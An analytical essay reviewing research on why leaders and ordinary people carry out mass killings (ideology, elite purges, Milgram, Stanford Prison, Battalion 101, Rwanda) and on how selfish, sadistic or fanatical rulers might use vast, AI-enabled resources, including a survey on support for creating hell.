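If leaders kill as a strategy, deliberate killing is poor evidence that they want the deaths for their own sake. A general who destroys villages to starve a guerrilla army wants to win the war, and might have spared the villagers if he had known another way to win it.

Valentino still gives ideology a role. Van der Maat reads Valentino as explaining killing in guerrilla wars by military need, and killing elsewhere by leaders' wish to remove groups that threaten their communist or racial vision of society. A strategy needs a goal, and ideology can supply it. Stalin, for example, could see better-off peasants as a problem only because he wanted to abolish private farming.

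Van der Maat doubts that ideology is enough to explain killing outside guerrilla wars. In roughly 40 per cent of episodes of mass indiscriminate violence, governments attacked people in areas they already controlled. Many also purged their own elites at about the same time. Purges provoke coups and massacres provoke armed resistance, so a committed ideologue who valued his own life would secure his power before starting a massacre.

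He argues that the massacre helps the ruler defeat his rivals. The ruler orders local officials to organise the killing of a minority. Those who obey tie themselves to him, while those who refuse reveal that they support someone else, and he can replace or kill them. People who gain from the violence join his coalition. His rivals lose their local supporters, so he can purge those rivals safely. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers also murdered reformist Hutu politicians and local Hutu officials who would not take part. Within two weeks, the genocide had reached every region under the government's control.

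Van der Maat tested this idea with new data on elite purges and mass violence between 1950 and 2004, and found that the two were closely linked. He estimates that this kind of killing caused 8 to 11 million deaths after 1945, compared with fewer than 4 million battle deaths in wars between states. The theory could also explain why a dictator might kill large numbers of peasants who could never have staged a coup.

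Fanatical ideology explains the timing of some massacres better than the choice of victims. Rwanda's extremists could hardly have organised a genocide of the Tutsi if many Hutu had not already regarded them as enemies. Van der Maat argues that leaders have room to choose within an ideology. Pol Pot, for example, took rice from Cambodia's north-west, where his rivals were based, and let the people there starve, although his version of communism did not require him to single out that region.

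Hitler fits the ideological account much better. He had the leaders of the Nazi stormtroopers murdered in 1934, when he saw them as rivals, but the systematic murder of Europe's Jews began in 1941, when he faced no serious challenger at home. A cautious believer would act in this order. The case falls outside van der Maat's data, which begin in 1950.

### Ideology as a justification

In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) rejects both the traditional view that killers pursue extraordinary utopian goals and the sceptical view that ideology is only an excuse. He estimates that between 80 and 200 million people have died in mass killings since the start of the twentieth century, compared with 34 million soldiers killed in that century's battles.

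He argues that the most important ideas behind mass killing are extreme versions of ordinary ideas about security. Every state has police and an army, and almost everyone accepts that some violence against dangerous enemies is justified. People he calls security hardliners extend this reasoning to civilians. They describe the victims as threats, as guilty of serious crimes and as outsiders. They present killing as a tough, soldierly duty that will bring great benefits, and dismiss every alternative.

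This kind of ideology can influence people who don't believe it. An official may doubt that a minority is plotting treason and still sign a deportation order because the accusation gives him a respectable reason to obey. Leaders also need a justification to recruit helpers, win over the public and tell organisations whom to attack. Explaining why ordinary people accept such justifications doesn't explain why leaders choose to kill.

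Leader Maynard defines ideology as any distinctive political worldview that guides thought and action. This definition is so broad that his claim that every mass killing has an important ideological side is hard to disprove, and Althaus's group of "non-fanatical" killers would largely disappear. The useful part of his argument is the prediction that similar crises lead to different outcomes depending on how strong the hardliners are.

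His account includes killings that are hard to call fanatical. In the Second World War, British and American bombers killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in German and Japanese cities, and their governments defended the raids as a military necessity. He also points out that killing for security often makes the killers less secure. Guatemala's military rulers, for example, massacred Maya communities and drove many Maya to join the guerrillas. Rulers who were only calculating their interests should have stopped, so they must have misjudged the threat, and ideology is one likely reason.

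### Leaders who killed and leaders who did not

A list of atrocities can't show how much fanaticism raises the risk of mass killing, because it leaves out the fanatical regimes that killed few people and the far more numerous ordinary ones that killed nobody. Kim's study of revolutionary leaders included both kinds of regime. He also counted each new mass killing once, whatever its death toll, so a few very deadly events could not dominate the result.

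The extra risk came mostly from leaders with exclusionary ideologies. Kim took this category from Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr, whose classification Monty Marshall later updated. Their examples include strict forms of Marxism–Leninism, doctrines of ethnic superiority, rigid anti-communism and states under Islamic law that ban the expression of other religions. About half of the revolutionary leaders held such an ideology.

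After Kim's adjustments, the odds of starting a mass killing were about 7.5 times as high for revolutionary leaders with an exclusionary ideology as for leaders who had taken office by regular procedures (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 21). For revolutionary leaders without such an ideology, the odds were about 1.8 times as high (0.7 to 5). The difference between the two groups of revolutionaries is unlikely to be due to chance. For comparison, a civil conflict in the previous year multiplied the odds by a little under six.

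Even so, at least 25 of the roughly 43 leaders with such an ideology began no mass killing in those years. The estimate is also somewhat circular, like the atrocity count, because the people who classified a regime's ideology knew what the regime had done.

Scott Straus's comparison of African countries, which Kim cites, partly addresses this problem by looking at ideas that leaders had expressed before a crisis. In Rwanda and Sudan, where political leaders had defined the nation around one main group and excluded others, severe crises turned into genocide. Similar crises did not lead to genocide in Ivory Coast, Mali and Senegal, where leaders had embraced pluralism. Five countries is a small sample, but the result supports Leader Maynard's prediction.

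### Did belief come before power?

Leaders' writings from before they ruled are the best evidence that they held fanatical ideas before they decided to kill. If they had adopted those ideas only afterward, ideology would explain little of the killing.

Hitler's hatred clearly came before his power. He published the first volume of *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor. In it he divided humanity into superior and inferior races and argued that violence would waver unless it rested on a fanatical outlook. A letter from September 1919 is even better evidence, because he did not write it to win votes. Days after attending his first meeting of the tiny party that became the Nazis, he told a correspondent that the final aim must be to remove the Jews altogether. He did not say that he meant murder, and the Nazis at first tried to force Jews to emigrate, so these writings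 don't prove that he already had a plan for genocide.

Lenin's writings show certainty and acceptance of violence well before the Bolsheviks took power in 1917. In 1913 he wrote that "the Marxist doctrine is omnipotent because it is true". In 1906 he had called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination", a phrase that Althaus and his co-authors quote as evidence of early fanaticism. It is weaker evidence in context, because Lenin was drawing lessons from a failed uprising in Moscow and meant an armed struggle against the tsar's forces. Mao is a clearer case, because in a 1927 report on the peasant movement, 22 years before he ruled China, he wrote that a brief reign of terror was necessary in every rural area.

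Private statements are another test of belief, since someone who is only pretending has less reason to do so among friends. At a dinner in November 1937, Stalin proposed a toast to the complete destruction of anyone who threatened the unity of the state by deeds or even thoughts, along with their families. Georgi Dimitrov, who led the international communist organisation in Moscow, recorded it in his diary. The toast shows that Stalin talked much the same way in private as in public, but it doesn't prove he believed what he said, because his guests were already frightened and he may have wanted to frighten them further.

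Historians searched the early writings of these men because they had all become mass killers. Many other revolutionaries wrote just as violently but never gained power, or gained it and killed far fewer people. Conversely, Slobodan Milošević spent his early career as a banker and communist official and embraced Serbian nationalism only in 1987, when it helped him take control of the party in Serbia. The forces he later backed in Bosnia carried out mass killings in the name of that nationalism, whether or not he believed in it.

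### Dark traits and extremist views

The leaders of fanatical movements often had dark traits too, so the deaths attributed to fanaticism are largely the same ones that others attribute to malevolent rulers. The two shares therefore can't be added together.

Althaus and his co-authors cite research linking dark traits to support for extremist ideologies, but give no figures for the strength of the link. Some of the link may come from how psychologists measure extremism. One widely used questionnaire on militant extremist thinking has separate scales for approval of violence, belief that the world is vile and belief in a divine mission. A callous person is likely to score high on approval of violence even without a political cause, so dark traits could correlate with the total score even if they did not make people more ideological. A correlation with absolute certainty or hatred of an out-group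 would be more informative.

If dark traits and fanaticism are really linked, the most natural explanation is that personality comes first. Cruel people, for example, may take up a doctrine that permits cruelty, and narcissists may enjoy leading a movement meant to save the world. Narcissism may also help to create ideologies. Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung each put himself at the centre of his own version of Marxism. People can change their politics within a few years, while dark traits seem to change much less, so judging by timing alone, the traits are more likely to be the cause.

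Fanaticism could also make people more callous, because fanatical movements try to make their members ruthless. In 1918 a Bolshevik newspaper told its readers to make their hearts "cruel, hard, and immovable". Someone who has spent years in such a movement might honestly deny that hurting people makes them uncomfortable, and would then score higher on a Dark Factor questionnaire than they would have before joining. Trauma or humiliation might also make some people both more callous and more attracted to extreme ideas. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by measuring young people's personalities and following them for years to see who joins extremist movements and whose scores change afterwards.

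Whichever way the influence runs, most fanatics can't be malevolent in any clinical sense if the rough estimate by Althaus and his co-authors is right. Using surveys of support for ideological violence, they put the number of fanatics at 500 million to 1 billion, or 6 to 12 per cent of the world's population. Psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect 1 to 2 per cent of adults, so even if everyone with either condition were a fanatic, at least a third of fanatics would have neither, and the real proportion must be far higher.

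## Why do ordinary people carry out atrocities?

To kill hundreds of thousands of people, a dictator needs others to draw up lists, guard trains and fire guns, and he needs far more of them than there are psychopaths or committed sadists to recruit. After the Second World War, many social psychologists concluded that circumstances matter more than character, and that most people will do terrible things under the right kind of pressure. If that is true of followers, it may also be true of leaders, and looking for dark traits in leaders would then be a mistake.

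### Milgram's 23 experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, produced the most famous evidence for this view in 1961 and 1962. He recruited members of the public for what he called a study of memory. Each participant was a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When a teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. Psychiatrists who read the plan expected about one person in 800 to reach 450 volts. In the standard version, in which the learner cried out from the next room, 25 of 40 participants did.

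Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, with 780 participants in total, and the results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Overall, 43.6 per cent of participants went that far, and a majority did so in only eight versions.

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts | Share |
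|---|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two other "teachers" urged the participant to continue | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Standard version | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
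| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other "teachers" refused to continue | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The last row is good evidence that Milgram's experiments did not release a hidden taste for cruelty. Participants who could choose any shock almost never gave the strongest, although with 40 participants the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent. In Nick Haslam and colleagues' statistical model, the strongest influence was whether the experimenter explicitly told participants to raise the voltage. Women obeyed about as often as men.

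For ethical reasons, nobody has repeated the full procedure with ordinary volunteers in recent decades. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped his 70 participants at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. In his standard version, 70 per cent were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's participants. In Milgram's experiments, 79 per cent of those who passed that point continued to the end. At the same rate, about 55 per cent of participants in Burger's standard version would have reached 450 volts. Burger had screened out people who might find the experience too upsetting, which could have raised or lowered the figure. In a Polish experiment, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017), 35 of 40 participants pressed all ten shock buttons. Telling half of them that they would later swap places with the learner made no clear difference.

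Milgram's own account of his work is less reliable than these numbers. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, reviews archival research showing that he adjusted the procedure until most people complied and edited his teaching film to play down resistance. Tape recordings show that the experimenter went well beyond the four standard prompts. Many participants also later expressed doubt that the shocks were real, which would make their behaviour much less alarming. Researchers who reanalysed Milgram's data for Scientific American report instead that participants overwhelmingly said afterwards that they had believed in the shocks, and ask why people would sweat and tremble over fake ones. Both sides rely on what people said after learning the truth, when someone who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious reason to claim he had known the shocks were fake.

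### Obedience or belief in a cause

Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. His work appeared soon after the philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of millions of Jews to their deaths. She described him as a diligent bureaucrat and coined the phrase "the banality of evil". The public came to link the two accounts.

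The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think both are wrong, and that people do harm when they identify with an authority and believe in its cause. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012) points out that Milgram's participants tended to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. After Milgram praised them for helping science, one wrote back that in a crazy world "every bit of goodness is needed". Haslam and Reicher also cite historians who found that Eichmann worked out many details of the deportations himself and defied his superior, Himmler, when he thought Himmler was going soft.

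The evidence from the prompts is weaker than it looks because the experimenter gave the order "you have no other choice" only to people who had already resisted three milder prompts, so it was bound to fail more often. Haslam and Reicher also asked social psychologists and students to rate how strongly participants in each version of the experiment would have identified with the experimenter, and these ratings predicted obedience. But the raters had not met the participants, and the psychologists among them may have known Milgram's results.

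Participants' own explanations partly support the theory. According to *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), 11 of 46 participants interviewed straight after Milgram's experiment said they had continued because it was important. More said they had not thought the learner was coming to real harm. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), participants gave another person real but bearable shocks, and those who obeyed cited science as a reason 31 times out of 70.

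Only 19 of 40 participants obeyed when Milgram moved his experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, and people often cite this result as evidence for the theory. But he had already run the same script at Yale with two different pairs of actors, and 26 of 40 participants obeyed one pair while 20 of 40 obeyed the other. A change of actors could therefore produce a drop as large as the one in Bridgeport.

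PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) reports that Kaposi and Sumeghy studied 136 recordings of the sessions and found that participants often broke the rules of the memory test, even those who went to 450 volts. Someone devoted to science would presumably have tried to run the test properly. Belief in a cause probably explains why some participants continued, while others were too flustered or embarrassed to stop.

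### Prisons at Stanford and on the BBC

In August 1971, Philip Zimbardo built a mock prison at Stanford University and randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners. He stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days because of the guards' cruelty. He concluded that their aggression was a "natural" result of wearing the uniform and holding the power that came with it.

Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* summarises the findings of Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher who went through the Stanford archives and interviewed about half of the participants. He published his findings in a 2018 book and a 2019 article. Zimbardo's team briefed the guards beforehand on how to make the prisoners miserable, and an assistant reprimanded those who were not tough enough. The prison rules, which Zimbardo said the guards had improvised, were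 almost identical to ones the assistant, an undergraduate, had written for a similar exercise in his dormitory. One prisoner said he had faked a breakdown because the staff would not let him leave, and the harshest guard, a drama student, said he had been playing a part for the camera.

Even though Zimbardo coached the guards in the Stanford prison experiment, some were merely strict and a few sided with the prisoners. In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (2019), Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel argue that Zimbardo led the guards by recruiting them to a worthy cause, prison reform. They cite a 1979 Australian experiment in which Lovibond and colleagues trained guards in three different styles. Only the guards trained in the authoritarian style produced anything like the hostility at Stanford.

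Character may have played a part as well. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and the other for "a psychological study". People who answered the first scored higher on aggressiveness, narcissism and Machiavellianism. This might explain why there were cruel men among the Stanford volunteers, but not why the guards behaved differently from the prisoners, since Zimbardo assigned the roles at random.

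Reicher and Haslam (2006), in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, describe a prison study they ran with the BBC, in which 15 men spent eight days as guards or prisoners without any coaching. The guards were uneasy about their role and reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. The men then set up a commune of equals. When it began to fail, a small group planned a much harsher regime, and the others resisted less and less. The researchers ended the study before the group could take over. One study of 15 men who knew they would be on television can't establish a general rule, but it does show that putting people in guards' uniforms is not enough by itself to make them cruel.

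### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In one documented case, ordinary men could choose whether to kill. Reserve Police Battalion 101 consisted of about 500 men from Hamburg, mostly working-class and too old for the army, with an average age of 39. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people from the Polish village of Józefów. He then said any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

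In July 1942, the commander of the German Reserve Police Battalion 101 let his men opt out of shooting the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. About a dozen did. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning estimated that a further 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting later, by hiding, working slowly or asking for another job. At least 80 per cent of the shooters carried on. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

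These men faced little punishment for refusing. When a captain began to berate the first man who stepped out, Trapp cut the captain off. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann declined to take part in any killing of Jews, and his superiors gave him other duties and eventually a transfer home. After the war, defence lawyers in trials of Nazi killers failed to produce a single case in which a man had suffered severe punishment for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians. Men who refused mostly faced scorn from their comrades, who called them weaklings.

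Browning explained the killing mainly by conformity. A man who stepped out left the shooting to his friends, and most men found it easier to take part. He divided the battalion into a core of eager killers, a larger group who shot when ordered but did not volunteer, and a minority who avoided it. He noticed that Zimbardo's guards had split in much the same way.

Daniel Goldhagen used the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that the men killed because they shared a German form of antisemitism and wanted the Jews gone. He pointed out that nobody had to shoot, yet the men were often gratuitously cruel and posed for photographs with their victims. In his view, conformity could not explain this behavior, or why so few accepted Trapp's offer to excuse them.

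Much of the dispute is about how far to trust what the men told West German investigators in the 1960s. Hardly any mentioned hating Jews. But by then the time limit for prosecuting manslaughter had run out, and a killing counted as murder if the killer had acted from "base motives", which included racial hatred. A policeman who admitted to antisemitism was therefore helping to convict himself. Goldhagen was right to distrust the men's silence, but it is not evidence of hatred, because they had reason to keep quiet whether or not they hated Jews.

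A specifically German hatred of Jews can't account for all of the killing. Browning pointed out that German units also murdered Poles and Soviet prisoners in huge numbers, and that Ukrainian, Lithuanian and Latvian units killed Jews under German command. Reserve Police Battalion 101 even included 14 men from Luxembourg, who do not seem to have behaved differently from the rest. Still, years of propaganda had placed Jews outside the community these men felt obligations to, and it is hard to imagine them shooting 1,500 people from Hamburg at their major's request.

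### Psychological tests at Nuremberg

Before and during the Nuremberg trial of senior Nazis in 1945 and 1946, the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the defendants intelligence tests and the Rorschach test, which asks people what they see in inkblots. All the defendants scored above average for intelligence. Kelley concluded from the inkblot records that the men were sane and that every country had people like them, but Gilbert thought the same records showed that several were psychopaths.

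In the 1970s Molly Harrower gave Rorschach specialists some Nazi leaders' test records mixed with those of ordinary people, without saying whose they were. The specialists could not pick out the Nazis. Eric Zillmer and colleagues, in *The Quest for the Nazi Personality* (1995), added about 200 records from lower-ranking Nazis and collaborators and found no common personality type. This counts against the idea that all Nazis shared a disorder, but it is little evidence about callousness, which inkblots measure poorly. The studies also lack Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels, who killed themselves before anyone could test them.

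### Who killed in Rwanda

The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the killing during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, or 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men. Omar McDoom, another political scientist, put the share of Hutu men who committed violence at about one in five. Western surveys suggest that 3 per cent of men are psychopaths. If that rate held in Rwanda and every psychopath had joined in, they would have made up only about a fifth of the killers in Straus's estimate.

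Straus interviewed 210 men who had confessed to taking part in the Rwandan genocide and were serving sentences. Most were farmers and fathers who resembled other Hutu men in age, schooling and work, and most said they had got on well with Tutsi neighbours. They said they had killed because they feared the advancing Tutsi-led rebels and because other Hutu threatened or pressured them. Prisoners have good reason to describe themselves as frightened rather than hateful, so these answers may understate hatred. Straus also concluded that a minority of especially violent men, together with soldiers and militias, did most of the killing, so the share of men who took part doesn't show how much their violence varied.

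McDoom mapped the homes of 3,426 people in one community in southern Rwanda to avoid relying on stated motives. People were more likely to have joined the violence if others in their household or nearby had done so, and the likelihood rose with the proportion of participants around them. Neighbours and relatives might also have shared the same fears or grudges, but the pattern fits recruitment through personal contact. In other work, McDoom found that the killers tended to have more social connections than those who stayed out.

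### Leaders with aims and followers with hands

Milgram's results show how much depends on what the person in charge wants, though people often use them to argue that character doesn't matter. Obedience was 62.5 per cent when the experimenter told people to go on, 20 per cent when a second experimenter told them to stop, and 2.5 per cent when nobody told them anything. If followers respond this strongly to authority, the aims of whoever holds it matter more.

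The same was true in Rwanda. In the southern region of Butare, the Tutsi prefect opposed the killing, and the region stayed mostly calm for nearly two weeks. Then the government dismissed him and the interim president came to urge the population on. Massacres began within days, though the local farmers were the same people as before.

This is compatible with Althaus and Baumann's view of malevolent rulers. They accept that economic, political and ideological forces largely shape history, and argue only that a leader's personality can also make a substantial difference, at least in an autocracy. An ideology, sincerely held or not, can persuade followers that the leader's aim is noble. Followers' characters matter too, because a ruler can choose which of them to use. When Battalion 101 later hunted for Jews hiding in the forests, officers often had more volunteers than they needed.

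Since a ruler can usually replace people who refuse, a few refusals rarely stop an atrocity. Those who avoided shooting at Józefów saved nobody, because their comrades shot the victims instead. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders led the army in. Refusal works better when it spreads, as it did in Romania in December 1989. Soldiers there fired on demonstrators for several days, but then the army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital that same day.

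Rulers have also made it easier for followers to take part by giving them less direct roles in the killing. Mass shootings distressed many of the men who carried them out, which was one reason the Nazis turned to gas. At Józefów the policemen shot people face to face, but afterwards they mostly rounded up victims for the death camps or guarded them while others shot. Milgram's participants were likewise most compliant when someone else pressed the switch.

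Leaks are harder to contain, because one person can be enough to expose a plan. In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, told Danish politicians that the occupiers were about to round up the country's Jews. More than 7,000 escaped to Sweden, and the Germans caught fewer than 500. In 1941 the Nazis' gassing of disabled patients was so widely known that a Catholic bishop denounced it from the pulpit. Hitler stopped the gassing programme that August, but doctors went on killing patients by starvation and injection.

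A plan is much harder to keep secret when more people must know about it. If each of 1,000 participants has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 86 per cent. With 20 participants it is 4 per cent. A ruler's need for many helpers has therefore partly restrained atrocities, and this restraint would weaken if machines could do the helpers' work.

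## Would a selfish ruler or a fanatic do more harm with vast resources?

A ruler who no longer needed human helpers and controlled far more than he could consume would be much less constrained than past dictators were. How he used the surplus would depend on what he valued for its own sake. Althaus similarly argues that in a world of great abundance, people will disagree less about practical questions such as how to create jobs and more about terminal values.

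Five simplified types of ruler make the comparison easier. A real ruler can fit several types at once. Stalin, for example, was probably at least callous and fanatical.

| Ruler | Weight given to other people's welfare | Likely use of the surplus | Open to a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Small but positive | His own pleasures, then perhaps other people | Yes, cheaply |
| Callous | None | His own projects, whatever they cost others | Yes, at a price |
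| Sadistic | Negative, at least for some people | Cruelty, for as long as he enjoys it | Sometimes |
| Fanatical | Positive for believers, negative for enemies | The cause, including punishment | Rarely |
| Broadly benevolent | Large and positive | Other people's welfare, as he understands it | Yes |

### How much would be enough?

Suppose one unit of resources pays for one comfortable life, and a ruler controls a trillion units. If he is purely selfish, his satisfaction might grow with the logarithm of what he consumes. One unit would give him 0 points and each tenfold increase would add one, so a trillion units would give him 12. If he gave up 99 per cent of them, he would still have ten billion units and 10 points. A fanatic who wants to convert or punish as many people as possible may gain satisfaction in proportion to his resources, so the same loss would reduce his satisfaction by 99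 per cent.

This matters most when the ruler has rivals. Suppose they offer him 1 per cent of everything, and if he refuses, they fight for all of it and the loser keeps one unit. The selfish ruler should accept unless his chance of winning is above 83 per cent (10 points divided by 12). The fanatic should fight even if his chance is only slightly above 1 per cent. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values may each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. Even a fanatic with a 30 per cent chance of winning would do better to accept 40 per cent of the resources than to fight. A ruler whose goals grow in proportion to resources needs a larger share to be satisfied, but those goals alone don't make him refuse to bargain.

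A selfish ruler might also give most of his surplus away. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains why. Selfish wants usually level off as people get richer, while the wish to do good levels off more slowly or not at all. With enough wealth, even someone with a weak wish to do good gains more by spending the next unit on that than on himself. Suppose the ruler in the example also gains one point for every billion units he spends on other people. He would do best to consume about 430 million units and spend the remaining 99.96 per cent on others.

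The same arithmetic applies to worse desires. If he had no wish to help anyone, but gained one point for every billion units he spent on making people suffer, he would spend 99.96 per cent on cruelty. If he had fewer than 430 million units, he would spend nothing on it. A desire too weak to affect his behaviour as a private citizen, or even as a billionaire, could determine how he used almost everything he controlled.

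MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat the argument from abundance with caution. Some selfish wants may never level off. A ruler might want twice as many blissful copies of himself, galaxies as collector's items, or more shrines than his rival has. Today's billionaires also give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in roughly $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they donate about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

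A ruler whose wants do level off may also hand his resources to someone worse. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* predicts that such people will trade away most of what they own to people whose wants keep growing. A fanatic's wants keep growing, so he could be one of the buyers.

### Why fanatics may be the worst

*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* ranks malevolence and fanaticism as more dangerous than ordinary selfishness because malevolent and fanatical people can resist changing their values and can regard other people's suffering as a gain. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics are worse than most malevolent people, whose wants tend to be self-centred and opportunistic, so others can more easily buy them off. Many people with strong dark traits also wish they didn't have them,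 whereas fanatics are usually proud of their hatreds.

Fanatics can see punishment as a duty. Most people are somewhat retributive, but they want to punish only a few serious wrongdoers, and not forever. A fanatic may think that everyone who rejects his ideology deserves to suffer, and that no punishment is too long. Unlike a sadist, who can stop when he gets bored with cruelty, a fanatic who punishes from duty has a reason to continue even when it no longer satisfies him.

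Fanatics also tend to reject compromise, because they won't trade some things, such as a holy site or racial purity, for anything. Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981 and Israel's prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 were both murdered by extremists from their own side who objected to a peace deal. Bargaining is difficult even with fanatics who are willing to talk, because people who know that a ruler considers them evil have little reason to believe his promises, though they will believe his threats.

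The historical record on whether fanatics compromise is mixed. In 1918 Lenin gave up enormous territory to make peace with Germany, and in 1921 he allowed some private trade to rescue the economy. But he made both concessions because he was weak. A ruler with overwhelming power would not face that pressure, so Lenin's example is only slightly reassuring.

Some philosophers hope that humanity will go through a "long reflection", a period of careful thought about values before anyone makes irreversible decisions. A fanatic already feels certain which values are right, so he would see delay as a risk and locking in his own values as an achievement.

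Fanatics may also object to most futures that other people would welcome. In the early 1990s, members of a strict Islamic study group in Saudi Arabia banned *The Smurfs*, a children's cartoon, as a Western plot to corrupt their society. A ruler with a long list of such prohibitions could consider a world full of happy people an abomination. Some absolute values rule out far fewer futures. A ruler who would never give up human rights can accept a huge variety of societies, as long as nobody kills or tortures people in them.

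### How many people would create a hell?

Althaus and his co-authors looked for evidence that people really want endless punishment by surveying 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The survey asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, a little later, what share deserves unbearable pain forever. The researchers kept the answers of the 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a valid adult age, and gave two shares that added up to no more than 110 per cent.

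People counted towards the main result only if they did all of the following:

- agreed, by choosing at least 5 on a seven-point scale, that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever"
- chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain
- answered that at least 1 per cent of the world's people, or about 80 million, deserve unbearable pain forever

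The researchers also tried two other statements in place of the first one, keeping the rest of the criterion the same.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

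Random clicking can't explain these rates. If the duration question had ten options, a random clicker would meet the criterion about 4 per cent of the time. Someone who always chose the most extreme answer would fail the test on percentages, because 100 per cent of humanity can't deserve both bliss and torment.

The wording is a bigger problem. The words "evil" and "deserving" make agreement more likely, since people who accept that someone deserves a punishment have almost accepted that the person should get it. Althaus and his co-authors suspect that some respondents read quickly and were only expressing disapproval of evil people. Others may have wanted hell as a deterrent without wanting anyone to be in it. The 1 per cent threshold is also less strict than it looks. If the slider moved in whole percentages, someone thinking of a few thousand mass murderers would have had to choose between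 zero and 1 per cent, which is 80 million people.

Many respondents contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with creating hell, but only 25 per cent both agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met the full criterion. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani sample had passed the checks, so the country's low rate is weak evidence about Pakistanis in general. A stricter selection of 748 people from all six countries gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

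The differences between countries are also hard to interpret because the researchers recruited the American and British respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the others through another company, Positly. In the American Prolific sample, 39 per cent were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent in a Positly sample of Americans, which was much closer to the national figure. The samples were also small. If the six countries contributed equally, each had only about 180 respondents, and the true rate behind a measured rate of 12 per cent could be anywhere from about 7 to 17 per cent.

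Agreement with creating hell correlated at .25 with sadism and at .26 to .37 with several statements about fanaticism. The strongest correlation was with the view that society should always uphold the respondent's own core principles, whether or not other people agree. Correlations of this size are ordinary in this field, and they don't imply that most people who endorsed creating hell are sadists or fanatics.

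The survey suggests that a noticeable minority of adults see nothing wrong with torturing millions of people when asked about it in the abstract, but it doesn't show that a tenth of adults would do it if they could. Religious belief does not seem necessary for this view, since the rate was high in mostly non-religious China. Most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous, because Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God, and Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed one. They add that holding such a view may be closer to acting on it than it seems, because a ruler with a sufficiently powerful AI might only have to tell it what he wanted.

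### Could better information change a fanatic's mind?

Fanatics' hatreds usually depend on factual claims that evidence could refute, while a sadist's pleasure does not. A believer who learned that his prophecy was a forgery, for example, would lose his justification for punishing anyone. On this argument, fanatics are less dangerous than sadists in the long run, at least if the fanatics are willing to consider evidence.

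The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wished to be. He suggested that even terrorists might end up with decent aims under this method, because anyone careful enough to build such an AI would also be humble enough to include the rest of humanity in the process. Althaus and his co-authors reply that a fanatical group could steal the technology without learning any humility.

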